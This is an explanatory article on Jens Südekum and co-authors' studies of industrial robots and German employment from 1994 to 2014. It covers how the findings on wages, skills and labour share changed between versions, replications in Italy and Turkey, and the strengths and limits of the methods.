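# Reception and influence of Jens Südekum's research on robots and jobs

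## What did the German robot papers find, and what changed between versions?

The German robot study is a series of papers on how industrial robots affected jobs and pay in Germany between 1994 and 2014. Jens Südekum, an economist at the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics (DICE), part of Heinrich Heine University, wrote it with three co-authors. They are Nicole Woessner, also of DICE when the study appeared; Sebastian Findeisen, then at the University of Konstanz; and Wolfgang Dauth of the University of Würzburg and the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), part of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. Südekum and his co-authors use a definition of an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable machine that can do several manual tasks, such as welding or packaging, without an operator. This excludes lifts and conveyor belts.

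Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues first published their results as a discussion paper, *German Robots* (2017). They reworked it as *Adjusting to Robots* (2018), and the *Journal of the European Economic Association* published the final version, *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021). All three versions found that robots reduced manufacturing employment, but new service jobs offset the loss, so total employment did not fall. The conclusions about wages, skills and labour's share of income changed between versions.

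### The question in 2017

Economists expect robots to affect employment in two ways. Robots take over tasks that people did, which eliminates jobs (the displacement effect). They also make production cheaper, so firms sell more and buy more from nearby firms, which creates jobs elsewhere in the local economy (here, the reallocation effect). Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

*Robots and Jobs*, by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, compared local labour markets in the United States with more and fewer robots. Dauth and colleagues summarised the result in 2017 as three to six jobs eliminated by each additional robot, with lower wages for almost every group. *Robots at Work*, by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, compared industries across countries and found higher productivity with no loss of total employment. Neither pair had administrative records of individual workers, so they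 could not trace who lost a job, kept one or found one elsewhere.

Germany had those records, and it also had more robots than the United States, with 7.6 per 1,000 workers in 2014 against 1.6. Manufacturing still supplied about a quarter of German jobs, compared with less than 9 percent of American ones. If robots destroy jobs on a large scale, one would expect to see the losses in Germany.

### From national robot counts to local exposure

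The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) surveys robot suppliers every year. Its counts cover each industry in each country, but there is no comparable count for single counties. Dauth and colleagues therefore followed Acemoglu and Restrepo in using a shift-share design, a method that gives each region a share of national industry changes according to its initial mix of industries. Their measure is the predicted robot exposure of county r:

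predicted exposureᵣ = Σⱼ (empⱼᵣ / empᵣ) × (Δrobotsⱼ / empⱼ)

Here empⱼᵣ is the number of people working in industry j in county r in 1994, empᵣ is the county's total employment, and empⱼ is the industry's employment nationwide. Δrobotsⱼ is the number of robots the industry added in Germany between 1994 and 2014. The sum runs over 25 industries.

In a hypothetical county with 10,000 workers, 2,000 work in an industry that added 100 robots per 1,000 workers nationwide, and the rest work in industries that added none. The county's predicted exposure is 2,000/10,000 × 100, or 20 robots per 1,000 workers, far above the German county average of 4.6. Three quarters of counties were at about 4.5 or less, because the car industry added by far the most robots and is concentrated in a few towns such as Wolfsburg and Ingolstadt. The exposure figure is only a prediction, so the hypothetical county's would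 still be 20 even if its plants had bought no robots.

The authors then compared employment growth over the twenty years across 402 counties, using social security records that leave out only civil servants and the self-employed. They controlled for the make-up of the local workforce, the initial mix of broad industry groups, trade with China and Eastern Europe, and investment in computers and communications equipment.

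If demand for German cars surged, carmakers might buy robots and hire people at the same time, and a simple comparison would wrongly attribute the new jobs to the robots. To avoid this, Südekum and his coauthors used robot adoption in the same industries in seven other European countries (Spain, Finland, France, Italy, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom) as an instrument, meaning an outside variable that predicts German adoption without sharing its local causes. If robots spread through car plants in all these countries at once, the likely reason is that robots got better at building cars. The estimate uses only the part of German adoption that follows this shared pattern. They also apportioned the foreign robots using German employment from 1984, before the robots of the period could have changed it.

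The argument for the instrument fails if foreign robots affect German jobs other than through robot adoption in Germany, or if the same demand shock hit all the countries at once. In their 2017 paper, Dauth and colleagues dropped France from the instrument, and then every euro country, and got similar results. The instrument makes little difference in the 2021 paper, where the estimated effect on manufacturing employment is −0.47 with it and −0.44 without it.

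### The results of the final version

Dauth and colleagues found that a county's total employment grew by 0.07 percentage points more over twenty years for each additional predicted robot per 1,000 workers, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Manufacturing employment grew by 0.47 points less and employment outside manufacturing by 0.72 points more, both with wide margins of error.

The jobs-per-robot figure is calculated from the effect of robots on jobs as a share of population. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the manufacturing share by 0.048 percentage points. Jobs covered by social security equalled about 28 percent of the population in 1994, so 1,000 workers correspond to roughly 3,570 residents, and 0.048 percent of 3,570 is a loss of 1.7 manufacturing jobs per robot. The same calculation for the rest of the economy gives a gain of 2.0 jobs.

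Nearly all of that gain came in business services such as IT, cleaning and security. The authors prefer the explanation that robot-using plants grew and bought more from local suppliers. They also mention that German firms have been outsourcing more, and that automation may speed this up. If a car plant outsources its cleaning, a manufacturing job becomes a service job even though the work is the same. The study does not separate such cases from new work, so some of the reallocation effect could be relabelling.

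The records also make it possible to split the manufacturing loss of 0.47 points by group of workers. Young people who entered the labour market after 1994 and did not go into manufacturing account for a little over half (0.25). People without a job in 1994 who did not enter manufacturing account for another 0.09. Workers already in manufacturing in 1994 account for a net loss of only 0.08. They were more likely to be at their original plant twenty years later (+0.17) but less likely to have moved to another manufacturing plant (−0.25).

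Robots seem to have made workers already in an industry more likely to stay at their plant. About 75 percent of this increase came from workers who changed occupation within the plant, typically moving to work with fewer routine tasks and a higher median wage. In counties more exposed to robots, a larger share of workers under 30 had a university degree and a smaller share had an apprenticeship. Most of the new service jobs went to people entering the labour market. For them, the loss of factory jobs meant starting a career in an office or a service firm instead, and the authors think this may have left them better off.

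Plants may have kept workers because retraining someone who knows the plant is profitable. Dismissal is also costly in Germany, and works councils (bodies elected by a plant's employees, with legal rights over dismissals and transfers) can bargain to prevent it. To examine the role of worker protection, Dauth and colleagues split the counties at the median of regional union membership in 1993. In the more unionised half, the retention effect was twice as strong (0.26 against 0.13), and the loss of manufacturing employment was about a third as large (0.26 against 0.75). They use union membership as a stand-in for worker protection and warn that the regions may differ in other respects. The margins of the two halves also overlap. Still, the pattern is consistent with institutions shifting the burden of automation from existing workers to people looking for their first job.

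To measure the effect on pay, the authors followed some 720,000 manufacturing workers, aged 22 to 44 in 1994, for twenty years. Average earnings hardly varied with robot exposure, but machine operators in more exposed industries earned less. Over the twenty years, the gap between an operator who started in an industry at the third quartile of exposure and one who started at the first quartile was about 41 percent of a year's initial earnings, or roughly 2 percent of starting pay each year. The abstract describes managers, engineers and scientists as beneficiaries, but the gains reported in the body of the paper are small and not statistically significant.

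### What changed between 2017 and 2021

| | 2017 paper | 2018 version | 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total employment, 1994–2014 | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Manufacturing jobs lost per robot | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Who bears the loss | solely young entrants | solely young entrants | mostly young entrants |
| Earnings of exposed workers | lower | lower | hardly changed on average; up at the original plant, down elsewhere |
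| Skill groups | graduates gain, workers with apprenticeships lose | workers with apprenticeships lose most | no clear skill bias |
| Labour's share of income | robots contribute to its fall | falls more in exposed counties | no estimate |

The drop from 2.1 to 1.7 jobs lost per robot is minor. Within the 2021 paper, the estimate ranges from 1.7 to 2.0, depending on which other shocks Dauth and colleagues control for. In 2017 they multiplied 2.12 jobs by the 130,428 robots installed over the period to get a national total of about 275,000 lost manufacturing jobs, or 23 percent of the sector's decline. They left this total out of the final version, where it would be about 222,000 at 1.7 jobs per robot, and warned in a footnote that comparisons between regions are a poor gauge of national effects.

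The 2017 paper analyzed the two decades separately and found significant overall job losses from robots in 2004–2014, a result that qualifies the headline finding but appears in none of the abstracts. The 2021 paper has no such split. It does include an estimate for the period ending in 2007, in which the manufacturing loss is 0.13 points instead of 0.47, so much of the displacement seems to date from the later years.

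The findings on wages changed more, and the change is easy to misread. In 2017 Dauth and colleagues wrote that job security for insiders came "at the cost of lower wages", and suggested that unions and works councils had accepted wage restraint to save jobs. A worker at the third quartile of exposure earned about €1,270 less over twenty years than one at the first. In 2021 they described average earnings as hardly affected, yet the corresponding gap was about €3,360. The gap grew partly because they regrouped the industries, which put the two quartiles further apart. The estimated effect of a single robot roughly halved, from −0.80 to −0.42 percent of a year's initial earnings, while its standard error rose from 0.29 to 1.11 because the final version treats workers in the same industry as far less independent of one another. The 2021 estimate therefore no longer shows a loss, but it doesn't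 rule out one as large as the 2017 estimate, which is well within the new margin of error.

Per robot, exposed workers spent 8.4 more days at their original plant over twenty years, and their earnings there rose by 2.1 percent of a year's initial pay. Because 8.4 days is 2.3 percent of a year, the additional days alone would account for the additional earnings, so these estimates are no evidence that a day's work at the plant paid better. The moves into better-paid occupations are separate evidence, and they do suggest better pay. For workers who left, the study links exposure to lower earnings at other manufacturers and in services.

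The finding on unions changed along with the wage result. In the 2018 version, Dauth and colleagues reported that robots did more harm to employment where industry-wide wage agreements left firms little room to adjust pay. In the 2021 paper, strong unions were associated with fewer lost manufacturing jobs. Readers could draw opposite lessons about organised labour from the two versions, but both results can be true because the first concerns wage agreements by industry and the second concerns union membership by region.

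The authors took the 2017 results on skills as consistent with skill-biased technological change, meaning technology that favours the better educated. Four years later they could not detect it. The point estimate is still higher for graduates, but the margins of error are too wide to rely on it, and a worker's occupation matters more than their level of schooling.

Early versions claimed that robots reduced the labour share, the part of total income that goes to workers, but this claim was later dropped. The 2017 evidence was indirect. Between 2004 and 2014, output per worker rose faster in counties more exposed to robots but pay did not, and Dauth and colleagues inferred that the gains went mostly to owners of capital. In 2018 they estimated the effect directly for the 372 counties with data. The labour share fell by 1.32 percentage points more in a county at the third quartile of exposure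 than in one at the first, and they believed theirs was the first study to show such an effect. The labour share was still among the questions on their presentation slides in December 2018.

The 2021 paper, in the authors' version of January that year, has no labour-share estimate in its text or online appendix. The appendix that Dauth and colleagues supplied still has a heading that reads "Employment Effects, the Labor Share, and Productivity", but the tables under it cover employment, wages and tasks. The productivity estimates are also missing, although the introduction still refers to positive productivity effects. Dauth and colleagues give no reason. The result may have failed a later check, or been cut at a referee's request or to meet a page limit. Its absence doesn't show that it was refuted, but it is not a finding of the published paper.

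This matters because the early claims spread. Böckler Impuls (2017), a bulletin of the Hans Böckler Foundation, which is close to the German trade unions, reported that automation was an important reason for the fall in the labour share over the past twenty years, but the underlying estimate covered only ten. Dauth and colleagues stated the link flatly in the abstract of their 2017 paper, but wrote in the conclusion that robots "seem to have contributed", and gave no figure for how much of the fall was due to robots. The CEPR edition carries a notice that citations should take account of the paper's provisional character.

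The 2017 paper's claims about lower wages and a falling labour share do not appear in the abstract that Dauth and colleagues published in the journal. The margins in the 2021 paper are not enough to prove that robots left German pay unchanged. Only the 2018 draft gives a figure for the labour share, and anyone who cites it should say that it comes from a draft.

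## Do studies of other countries and of firms abroad find the same?

Economists cite the German robot study often, and many of them cite its drafts. CitEc, which counts citations among economics papers, listed 298 for the 2021 paper on 20 August 2026, up from 140 in November 2024. Over the same period the count for the 2018 version rose from 37 to 69, and the count for the CEPR edition of the 2017 paper rose from 196 to 231. Some of that growth may come from older work that CitEc was slow to process. Still, the versions with the abandoned claims about wages and the labour share remain in circulation. The IAB edition of the 2017 paper has 223 citations, but these can't be added to the CEPR edition's count because the two editions share a title and CitEc may credit many citing papers to both.

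Two studies that copy the German design illustrate what economists cite it for. In *Robots and employment*, a Bank of Italy paper, Dottori (2020) contrasts job losses in the United States with none in Germany and asks which country Italy resembles. He finds Italy closer to Germany and suggests that employment protection may be one reason. In *Robots, Employment and Wages*, a study of Turkey, Aytun, Kılıcaslan and colleagues (2023) cite the German work for the finding that job gains in services offset losses in manufacturing. They attribute those gains to workers moving out of manufacturing, although most of the new German service jobs went to people entering the labour market. They also cite the 2018 draft for a negative effect on wages, but their reference list includes the 2021 paper, which found that average earnings hardly changed.

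### Italy and Turkey

Both studies apply the German method, first to local areas and then to individual manufacturing workers.

| | Germany | Italy | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Dauth and colleagues | Dottori | Aytun and colleagues |
| Years | 1994–2014 | 1991–2016 | 2014–2021 |
| Local areas | 402 counties | 784 local labour markets | 861 districts |
| Total employment | no clear effect | no clear effect | rises |
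| Manufacturing employment | falls | may fall, weak evidence | rises |
| Other employment | rises | no clear effect | rises, but less |
| Incumbent workers' time at their original employer | longer | longer | shorter |

Dottori's results for Italy match the German ones on total employment, but they don't clearly show the German pattern of a loss in manufacturing and a matching gain elsewhere. His estimate for manufacturing is negative, but it loses statistical significance in his preferred version, which has the same controls for trade and computing as the German study. Taken at face value, it would account for about 17 percent of the fall in Italian manufacturing employment over 25 years, compared with the 23 percent reported for Germany in early versions of that study. He finds no clear effect outside manufacturing. When he splits the country by how important robots were at the start, the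 results for the more robot-intensive half are closer to the German pattern, with a borderline significant loss in manufacturing and a more favourable effect on other employment.

The Italian evidence on individual workers matches the German findings more closely. People who worked in robot-heavy manufacturing industries in 1993 spent somewhat more days in work over the next 23 years, because they stayed longer with their original firm. Their daily pay there also rose slightly. Those who left worked a little less than comparable leavers from other industries. Dottori noted in 2020 that his wage results partly disagreed with the German ones, since the 2018 draft of the German study reported a general wage loss. The final version of that study removed most of the disagreement.

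He also looked at people starting work, which few of the other studies do. Between 1993 and 2016, the share of new workers who went into robot-heavy industries fell in the places more exposed to robots. He estimates that robots could explain about a fifth of the fall in manufacturing's share of new workers. This comes closest to replicating the German finding that the adjustment falls on new workers, and it comes from a country where the loss of factory jobs is in doubt.

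Predicted exposure in the Italian data can match actual conditions only loosely. Termini Imerese in Sicily is among the four most exposed local labour markets because it had a large car plant in 1991, the base year, but that plant shut in 2011. Melfi, in the southern region of Basilicata, is not in the top thirty because its car plant opened after the base year.

Turkey disagrees with Germany on almost everything. Aytun and colleagues found that employment grew faster in more exposed districts, about three times as strongly in manufacturing as elsewhere, with the largest gains among young workers. Average wages did not move. The authors checked for differences in growth before 2014 and found none. (The figures here are from the 2023 working paper; a journal version came out in 2026.)

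The estimated gain in Turkey seems far too large for robots to have created. One more predicted robot per 1,000 workers was associated with roughly 3.7 percent more employment over seven years, or about 37 jobs per robot, compared with two service jobs gained and 1.7 factory jobs lost per robot in Germany. The whole gain also comes from the car industry. Robots in other industries had no significant effect on total or manufacturing employment and were associated with fewer jobs outside manufacturing. So anything else that made Turkish car districts grow in those years would look like an effect of robots in this design if European car industries shared it.

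Aytun and colleagues propose that robots raise productivity more where there are few of them, as in Turkey, so firms expand instead of cutting staff. They could not check this, because their plant records contain no output data. They also take the growth of service jobs as proof that robots displaced factory workers, who then found work in services. That does not follow, because factory employment was growing faster than service employment. Their own worker records are also evidence against it, since people already in manufacturing lost working days at their original plant and had trouble finding jobs outside the sector. Yet these workers' total earnings rose. For incumbent workers, the Turkish result is therefore the opposite of the German one on job security and better on pay.

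Results for other poorer countries are mixed, so they don't settle whether Turkey is typical. Aytun and colleagues cite Massimiliano Calì and Giorgio Presidente, who found employment gains from automation in Indonesian manufacturing. Dottori cites a cross-country study in which Francesco Carbonero and co-authors found larger employment losses in emerging economies than in rich ones, which they linked to rich countries bringing production home.

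### Europe as a whole

Studies that pool European countries disagree. A 2018 study of regions in six European countries, by Francesco Chiacchio, Georgios Petropoulos and David Pichler, supports the German result least. According to Dottori's summary, it found that robots lowered the employment rate, though by less than in the United States, and had no significant effect on wages. Its data end in 2007, but that does not easily explain the disagreement, because most of the displacement in Germany came later.

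David Klenert, Enrique Fernández-Macías and José-Ignacio Antón reached a more favourable result. Dottori reports that in the 2020 version of their study, which covers 14 European countries, more robots were not associated with lower employment, even for low-skilled workers. Dottori describes this evidence as non-causal. Aytun and colleagues report that in the 2022 version, robot use was associated with more manufacturing jobs.

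Mammadov (2026), in *Automation and Jobs*, used data from 32 European countries and 18 industries between 1994 and 2019, and found that higher robot density was associated with fewer jobs in routine-intensive activities. This too is only an association. It is consistent with the displacement part of the German result, but routine jobs can decline whether total employment rises, falls or stays the same.

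*The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (2022) measured how often people left and found jobs in 16 countries. Where robot exposure was higher, slightly fewer workers left their jobs and slightly more people found one. The lower rate of separations is consistent with the German finding that workers stayed longer at their plants. The higher rate of job finding need not conflict with the German result for young people, because it includes jobs in services.

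Averaged across many studies, the estimated effect of robots on employment and wages is close to zero. In a master's thesis at the University of Canterbury, *A meta-analysis of the effect of robotics upon labour employment*, Tier collected 2,438 estimates from 32 studies and found little sign of a clear relationship between robots and employment. He also found no evidence that journals or authors had favoured either positive or negative results. In *Robots and Wages*, Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2025) gathered 2,468 estimates from 55 papers and found an overall effect on wages close to zero.

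An average like this is weak support for the findings on Germany in particular. If robots eliminated jobs in one country and created them in another, the mean could be zero even though robots affected jobs in every country. Jurkat and colleagues are more useful on why the estimates differ. They found that the choice of countries and control variables accounts for most of the variation. Dottori's manufacturing result, for example, fades as he adds controls. Jurkat and colleagues also found that researchers writing about the United States tend to select negative wage results, though they found little such selection in general. Some of the difference between the estimated wage effects for America and Europe may therefore come from which results researchers choose to report.

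### Growth at the expense of rivals

National robot counts do not show which firms bought the robots, so economists have used surveys, tax records, robot imports and even electricity use to identify them. They often find that firms that adopt robots grow, but the industry as a whole can still lose many jobs.

Suppose two competing firms each employ 100 people and sell 100 units a year. One of them buys robots, needs 30 percent less labour per unit, and cuts its price. Its sales rise to 160 units, so it now employs 112 people. The lower price attracts new customers and the market grows from 200 units to 210, which leaves the other firm with 50 units and 50 workers. The robot firm has hired 12 people, but the industry has lost 38 jobs. Someone comparing the two firms would see 62 more workers at the one with robots and might conclude that robots create jobs.

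The firm that adopts robots may not add workers either. To keep its 100 workers, it must sell about 143 units. At 130 units it would employ 91 people, and both firms could shrink. Whether adopters add or cut jobs depends on how many sales they win, so studies of different firms and markets are likely to disagree.

The studies disagree, according to Dottori's review of the early work. Michael Koch and co-authors found that Spanish firms that introduced robots gained jobs while competitors without robots lost them, much as in the example. Alessandra Bonfiglioli and co-authors, who used data on French robot imports, and James Bessen and co-authors, who studied Dutch firms, found job losses at the adopting firms after removing the effect of demand. Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo found that French adopters gained jobs and non-adopters lost them, with a net loss overall. Philippe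 Aghion and co-authors, who measured automation by the electricity that motors consume, found a net gain in France. The French results may differ as much because of how automation was measured as because of the robots themselves.

Di Giacomo and Lerch (2026), in *Robots and Non-Participation*, make the same distinction between winners and losers in Europe, where they say the job losses occurred in firms that did not adopt robots and became less competitive. In the United States, they write, each robot pushed four workers out of the labour force, some into early retirement or onto disability insurance.

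A firm can add jobs without taking customers from rivals if it opens a new market. According to Aytun and colleagues, Joonas Tuhkuri found that Finnish firms adopting new technology added workers because they used it to make new products, and had little interest in replacing workers.

This work helps explain why exposed German workers were more likely to stay at their plants and less likely to move to other manufacturers. Plants with robots may have kept their workers while competitors stopped hiring. This remains an inference, because the German exposure measure is the same for every plant in an industry. Comparisons between manufacturers leave out the service jobs that made up for the German losses, such as those at a cleaning contractor or software supplier that gained from a car plant's expansion. We also learn little from them about school-leavers who would once have gone into a factory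 and now start elsewhere.

### Why the results differ between countries

Employment protection is a popular explanation for the gap between Europe and the United States. Dottori suggests it for Italy, and Chiacchio and his co-authors used it to explain why the losses they found in Europe were smaller than the American ones. Aytun and colleagues reverse the argument, proposing that Turkish plants let workers go because dismissal is cheap. In each case the authors started with a result and looked for a national trait to explain it. None of these studies compares strict with weak protection while holding other factors fixed. The German comparison of strongly and weakly unionised counties is closer to a test, though only within one country. Protection also mostly explains who keeps a job and does not explain where two new service jobs per robot came from.

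*The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* tests the role of labour costs directly across countries. It finds that robots raised hiring and reduced separations more where labour was cheaper, above all for workers in routine occupations. Turkey fits this pattern for hiring but not for separations, since incumbent workers there spent less time employed at their plants. Germany is harder to explain because it is a high-wage country, and on labour costs alone one would expect its results to be among the less favourable in Europe.

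The mix of industries is another possible explanation for the different results, and Dottori lists it among the ways in which Italy resembles Germany more than America. His figures only partly support this explanation. In 2016 the car industry had more than half of all robots in both Germany and the United States, and a much smaller share in Italy. If that share decided the outcome, Germany's results should resemble America's. Dottori does point to a real difference in electronics, where American robot use has grown fastest, but none of these studies has shown that robots in electronics eliminate more jobs than robots in car plants.

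Export strength is perhaps the most natural explanation for Germany, and it follows from the two-firm example. If the firm that loses half its sales is in another country, the home country gains 12 jobs and the 50 losses are counted abroad. German carmakers sell all over the world, so this could explain much of the German result. Testing it would require checking whether robots did more for employment in plants that export. Dottori comes closest when he splits Italy by the share of jobs in tradable industries, meaning those whose products can be sold elsewhere, and finds no harm to total employment in either half. But that share doesn't measure exports, and since there was no overall effect to explain, the split could show little. A country that builds its own robots should also gain jobs in making them, but neither the Italian nor the Turkish study measures this, so it remains a conjecture.

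## How well do the methods hold up, and how far do the results carry?

All of these explanations assume the German result is correct, so it matters how precisely Südekum and his co-authors could measure it. Each of their estimates has a standard error, which indicates how far chance alone might have moved the result. The range within about two standard errors of an estimate should contain the true value 95 percent of the time.

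### Precision

The usual way of calculating standard errors treats counties in different parts of the country as independent observations. The economists Rodrigo Adão, Michal Kolesár and Eduardo Morales pointed out in 2019 that this can fail in a shift-share design. Wolfsburg and Ingolstadt are about 400 kilometres apart, but both depend on car making, so anything unmeasured that helps or hurts carmakers moves employment in both. Someone who treats them as independent will be too confident in the result. Adão and his co-authors proposed standard errors that treat counties as related to the extent that they share industries. Dauth and colleagues report both kinds in their 2021 paper, and the ranges below use the stricter kind.

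| Effect on employment growth per predicted robot per 1,000 workers, in percentage points | Estimate | Usual standard error | Stricter standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −0.466 | 0.160 | 0.293 | −1.04 to +0.11 |
| Other sectors | +0.724 | 0.327 | 0.458 | −0.17 to +1.62 |
| Total | +0.069 | 0.137 | 0.177 | −0.28 to +0.42 |

With the stricter standard errors, neither the loss in manufacturing nor the gain elsewhere is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The manufacturing loss is borderline, and it just reaches significance when the authors control for trade but not for investment in computers (−0.62, standard error 0.31).

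Multiplying the range for total employment by the average exposure, 4.64 robots per 1,000 workers, gives an effect of between −1.3 and +1.9 percent over twenty years. In a county of average size, with about 59,000 full-time jobs, that is between 770 jobs lost and 1,150 gained. Total employment in the data fell by 2.9 percent over the period, so robots could account for almost half of that fall or for none of it. The claim in the abstract that service jobs "fully offset" the manufacturing losses is stronger than the evidence supports. The best estimate of the net effect is close to zero, and a net loss much above 1.3 percent is unlikely.

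Whether the estimates show a difference between Germany and the United States depends on how the standard errors are calculated. The German estimate is a net gain of 0.3 jobs per robot. The usual method gives a range from 4.0 jobs lost to 4.6 gained, which overlaps with the American estimate of three to six jobs lost per robot. The method of Adão and his co-authors usually gives a wider range, but here it gives a narrower one, from 1.9 jobs lost to 2.5 gained, which excludes the American estimate.

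### Car towns and earlier trends

The design treats the uneven arrival of robots across 25 industries as a natural experiment. But the car industry added more than 100 robots per 1,000 workers while many industries added hardly any. The experiment is therefore small, and the effect of robots is hard to separate from whatever else happened to carmakers.

Dauth and colleagues split each county's exposure into robots in car making and robots in other industries. The job loss in manufacturing is about the same for both, at −0.44 and −0.47, but the job gain in other sectors is 0.71 for car robots and only 0.07 for the rest. They conclude that their main results are representative of manufacturing as a whole, but this is true only of the displacement effect. They accept that robots in car making drive the reallocation effect, and suggest that productivity rose most in car making, helped by exports.

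Car towns may also have gained service jobs for reasons unrelated to robots. The study controls for trade with China and Eastern Europe, but German carmakers also sell to America and the rest of Europe, and growing sales there would have brought work to local suppliers with or without robots. The margins of error are wide enough that the two estimates for service jobs may not differ. Still, this split provides little evidence of an offset for robots in food processing or plastics.

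Another objection is that manufacturing employment was already growing faster in the West German counties that would later be more exposed to robots. In the decade before the study begins, from 1984 to 1994, the difference was 0.35 points per future robot (standard error 0.23). When Dauth and colleagues repeat the comparison without their instrument in the online appendix, the difference is 0.40 (0.20), which is statistically significant.

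The authors reply that this trend can't explain the later loss because it ran in the opposite direction. They also tested whether places that had grown unusually fast were bound to fall back. When they controlled for each county's earlier growth, the manufacturing loss barely changed (−0.46 in both cases for West Germany). Counties that had grown faster before 1994 also tended to keep growing faster afterwards.

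The reply works less well for services. The earlier trend there was also positive (0.21, standard error 0.12), in the same direction as the later gain, and controlling for it lowers the gain from 0.68 to 0.54. This is a reason for caution about the size of the reallocation effect, but it does not refute the effect, because the comparison without the instrument shows no earlier trend in services.

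The finding that workers stayed longer at their plants seems to be the best supported of the study's results. When the authors ran the same test on workers from 1978 to 1994, before most of these robots arrived, the estimate fell from 8.4 extra days per robot to 0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### From counties to the country

The authors themselves warn that regional comparisons are a poor gauge of national effects. A comparison between counties can't detect anything that affects all of them alike. If robots make cars cheaper, buyers everywhere have more money left for other things, and the jobs this creates appear in both exposed and unexposed counties.

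The comparison can also count a worker's move from another region as a job gain. Of the 0.72-point gain outside manufacturing, 0.21 points came from people who had been working in a different region in 1994. Their arrival adds to the county's employment, but it adds to Germany's only if someone else filled the jobs they left.

If counties were drawing jobs from their neighbours, the gain should shrink as the areas get larger, because more of the moves would then take place within one area. It falls from 0.72 with 402 counties to 0.52 with 258 labour markets and 0.43 with 141 commuting zones, but these differences are well within the margins of error, so they are only a hint of such moves. Dauth and colleagues defend the regional method by arguing that many adjustments take place locally and that the method is more transparent than the alternative of modelling the whole economy.

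### Where the robots actually are

The IFR's counts cover about 90 percent of the world robot market, but predicted exposure is calculated as if each industry's robots were spread evenly over its workers.

Robots in Germany are concentrated in a small share of plants. Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier (2023), in *Robot Adoption at German Plants*, used an IAB survey of 15,307 plants, which added questions about robots in 2019. Only 1.55 percent of German plants used robots in 2018. The share was 8.2 percent in manufacturing and 24 percent among car and car-parts plants. Robot users tend to be large, and in manufacturing they employed about 30 percent of all workers. The 5 percent of users with the most robots owned more than half of the total.

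The distribution of robots across industries is very similar in the survey and the IFR data, so the industry counts seem sound and the problem is in using them to predict exposure by county. If the prediction errors were random, they would make the estimates less precise without biasing them. But Deng and colleagues found that robot users were about four times as large as other plants in the same industry and state, and more likely to export. Predicted exposure is therefore probably too low in counties with big exporting plants and too high in counties with small workshops. A figure such as 1.7 jobs lost per robot is best read as the effect of working in a county whose industries were automating, rather than the effect of a plant installing a robot.

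The survey also places about a quarter of German robots outside manufacturing in 2018, but the German study treats robots as much rarer there. Timing explains part of the gap, since the number of robots outside manufacturing more than doubled between 2014 and 2018.

### What happens inside German plants

Plant records allow a direct test of the study's explanations. In *Robots, Occupations, and Worker Age*, Deng, Müller and colleagues (2024) used an event study to follow manufacturing plants before and after they installed their first robot and compare them with plants that never had one. In a German summary of the results, *Wie Roboter die betriebliche Beschäftigungsstruktur verändern*, Müller and Plümpe (2025) report that employment was 5 percent higher and hiring 24 percent higher in the year the robot arrived. The number of workers aged 20 to 34 rose by about 12 percent that year and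 was 14 percent higher a year later. Plants also employed more engineers, technicians and managers. The number of people in simple manual jobs did not change, but turnover among them rose.

This seems to contradict the regional finding that young people entering the labour market bore most of the loss of manufacturing jobs, but Deng, Müller and colleagues (2023) argue in an earlier version of the plant study that the two are compatible. Regional figures combine plants that adopt robots with competitors that don't, and the competitors may be the ones that stopped hiring young people. In their data, the number of young workers fell at plants without robots.

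That explanation is plausible, but the plant study does not test it. Young workers may have become scarcer at plants without robots simply because the German workforce was ageing. The authors also argue elsewhere in the paper that adopters can't have done much harm to the plants they are compared with, because adopters are few and manufacturers compete internationally. Both arguments can hold only if each competitor lost a little and there were enough competitors for the losses to add up.

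The two studies also measure different things. The regional study covers all manufacturing in a county over twenty years, including car factories that had used robots for decades. The 2023 version of the plant study covers 116 plants that bought their first robot between 2015 and 2018, and follows them only until the year after. New hires tend to be young, so some of the shift towards young workers would occur in any expansion. Deng and colleagues warn that their estimate for total employment may be too high, since a plant with many orders might buy a robot and hire staff for the same reason. The plant results don't contradict the regional ones, but they do rule out the interpretation that robots replace young workers in the plants where they are installed.

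### Works councils

The 2021 paper attributed part of its retention effect to worker protection, but its evidence was a comparison of regions with strong and weak unions. Two of its authors have since tested the idea with much better data in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025). The study matched production workers in plants that installed their first robot with similar workers in plants that had none, then compared plants with and without a works council. It used data on 17,721 workers in 718 plants.

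In plants with a works council, workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to stay after robots arrived than their matched counterparts elsewhere. This is a large effect, given that about 12 percent of workers leave their plant within three years. There was no such effect in plants without a works council. Older workers were most at risk. In plants without a works council, the share of them in any job fell by about 3 percentage points over three years.

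Works councils also protected the pay of workers in routine manual jobs, though they have no formal right to bargain over it. When plants adopted robots, these workers took wage cuts if there was no works council, while their pay stayed roughly constant if there was one, a difference of about 3.5 percent. For production workers as a whole there was no difference. This fits the 2021 paper, in which average earnings hardly changed but machine operators lost earnings.

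The study also helps explain why newcomers lose out. Plants with works councils hired fewer people around the time the robots arrived, but they kept and retrained their existing workers, and their total employment developed much like that of other adopters. During adoption, their share of workers in training was 14.5 percentage points higher than in plants without a works council, up from about 5 points beforehand.

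Works councils raised retention only where replacements were easy to find. Where labour was scarce, plants with and without a council kept their workers at similar rates, presumably because managers wanted to keep them anyway. Unemployment in Germany was high for much of the period from 1994 to 2014, so institutions may have mattered more then than they would in a country short of workers.

These comparisons are also limited because works councils are not assigned at random. Councils exist where employees have set them up, and plants that have one tend to be larger and more productive. Findeisen and colleagues matched workers on plant size and got similar results when they allowed large and small plants to develop differently. They describe their findings on training and hiring as patterns, not causal effects.

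### From industrial robots to AI

The German data stop in 2014 and cover industrial robots but not software. Robots have changed since then. In their survey of German plants, Deng and colleagues note the rise of smaller, cheaper robots that can work alongside people.

Südekum and his co-authors did not claim that their results extend to AI. In the conclusion of the 2021 paper, Dauth and colleagues wrote that the effects of AI and machine learning on workers will depend partly on how labour market institutions are designed, and called for more research. They left open whether new jobs will again make up for lost ones.

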